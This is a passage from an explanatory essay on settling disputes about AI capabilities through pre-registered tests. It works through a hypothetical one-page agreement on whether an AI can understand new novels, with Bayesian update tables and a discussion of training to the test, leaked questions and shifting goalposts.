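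In the last case, declaring the test void would be a mistake, because someone who expected to lose could escape by breaking the rules.

### A one-page agreement about novels

Suppose Ines believes that AI can understand a new novel and Karl doubts it. After a pilot with three novels, they sign this page on 1 March 2027 and attach the full protocol for novels.

| Term | What they agree |
|---|---|
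| Claim | An AI system can answer questions about a new mainstream novel as reliably as an ordinary careful reader |
| Material | 50 novels, drawn by public lottery from those due out between September and November 2027 |
| System | One model version, which Ines names before any manuscript leaves a publisher, and at most $20,000 of computing |
| Pass | The system falls below the human pass mark on no more than five novels |
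| Judges | Five graders mark each novel. Three named referees rule only on leaks, replacements, misconduct and whether the test is void |
| Costs | A foundation with no stake in the result pays the $180,000 for readers and graders, and Ines pays for computing |
| Deadline | The referees announce the result by 31 March 2028 |
| Void if | There are fewer than 50 usable novels by the deadline, or the human pass mark is below 15 out of 20 |
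| Stakes | $1,000 each |
| Publication | This page at once, and all questions, answers and marks after the result |

They also write down how likely they think the claim is to be true, which is 90% for Ines and 20% for Karl. To keep the arithmetic simple, they suppose that a system fails 5% of novels if the claim is true and 20% if it is false. The system would then pass a sound test with a probability of 96.2% if the claim is true and 4.8% if it is false. They also allow a 10% chance that some undetected fault makes the result no better than a coin toss. The chance of a pass is then 0.9 × 0.962 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 92%, if the claim is true, and about 9% if it is false. From these figures, they can use Bayes' rule to work out how confident each of them should be in the claim after a pass or a fail.

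| | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the claim is true, before the test | 90% | 20% |
| Probability that the system will pass | 83% | 26% |
| Probability that the claim is true, after a pass | 99% | 71% |
| Probability that the claim is true, after a fail | 45% | 2% |
| Probability that the claim is true, if the test is void | 90% | 20% |

Karl and Ines each expect to profit from an even bet, and each has promised to change their view a lot after an unwelcome result. Their figures allow for a faulty test, so the loser can put some of the blame on it. Karl's figures imply a 19% chance that the test was faulty if the AI passes, and Ines's imply a 30% chance if it fails. Anyone who claims a higher chance should have to point to a specific fault.

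Ines and Karl should agree to use the actual number of failed novels to update their beliefs, even though the money depends only on the pass mark. Karl would owe $1,000 after exactly five failures, but if the test is sound, that result is only about twice as likely from the better system as from the worse one. He should therefore raise his probability only to about 36%. No failures would favour the better system by more than 5,000 to one.

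Consciousness researchers are trying something similar. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* is part of an adversarial collaboration called Intrepid. Each side registers its predictions, and a Bayesian analysis compares how well the theories did.

### Moving targets and moving goalposts

Some people doubt that any fixed test can settle a claim about AI. Once a test is public, companies can train systems to pass it, and scores may rise without much change in the ability being tested. The side that loses the dispute can also reject the test by saying it never measured what mattered.

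Testers usually guard against training to the test by controlling the material. Secret questions work until they leak, and outsiders have to trust whoever keeps them. Fresh material, such as unpublished novels, requires less trust from outsiders but can be used only once. If the material is renewable, testers can repeat the procedure with new cases. Publishers release new novels every season, and Bosse and colleagues took less than a week to produce their 1,499 questions from news stories and company forecasts.

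Even with new material, a company can train a system on the test's format, for instance by having it practise 60-word answers with citations. This is a problem only if the system learns what graders like without getting better at questions about novels in general, which is what the claim is about. The opponents can check by asking the system about some of the same novels in a different form, such as a conversation, and having new graders judge the answers.

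Whatever material a test uses, the loser can still reject it, and is sometimes right to. Barnett conceded, though he would have been foolish to ignore what he had learned about his milestones. Marcus likewise accepted the verdict on the five pictures before asking for harder ones. A sceptic who says "AI can do this, but it still can't do that" is fairly making a new claim, as long as they don't pretend that the old claim always meant the new one. A published agreement makes the difference easy to see. Believers also change their claims when they answer a failure by saying that the next model will pass.

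If Karl blames a pass on luck, he and Ines can repeat the test with the next season's novels. A system that fails 20% of novels would pass two sound tests in a row only about once in 430 tries. Repetition won't help if the same fault affects both tests, such as graders who are too easily impressed by fluent prose. If Karl suspects such a fault, he should have to say before the new novels come out what he wants to change.
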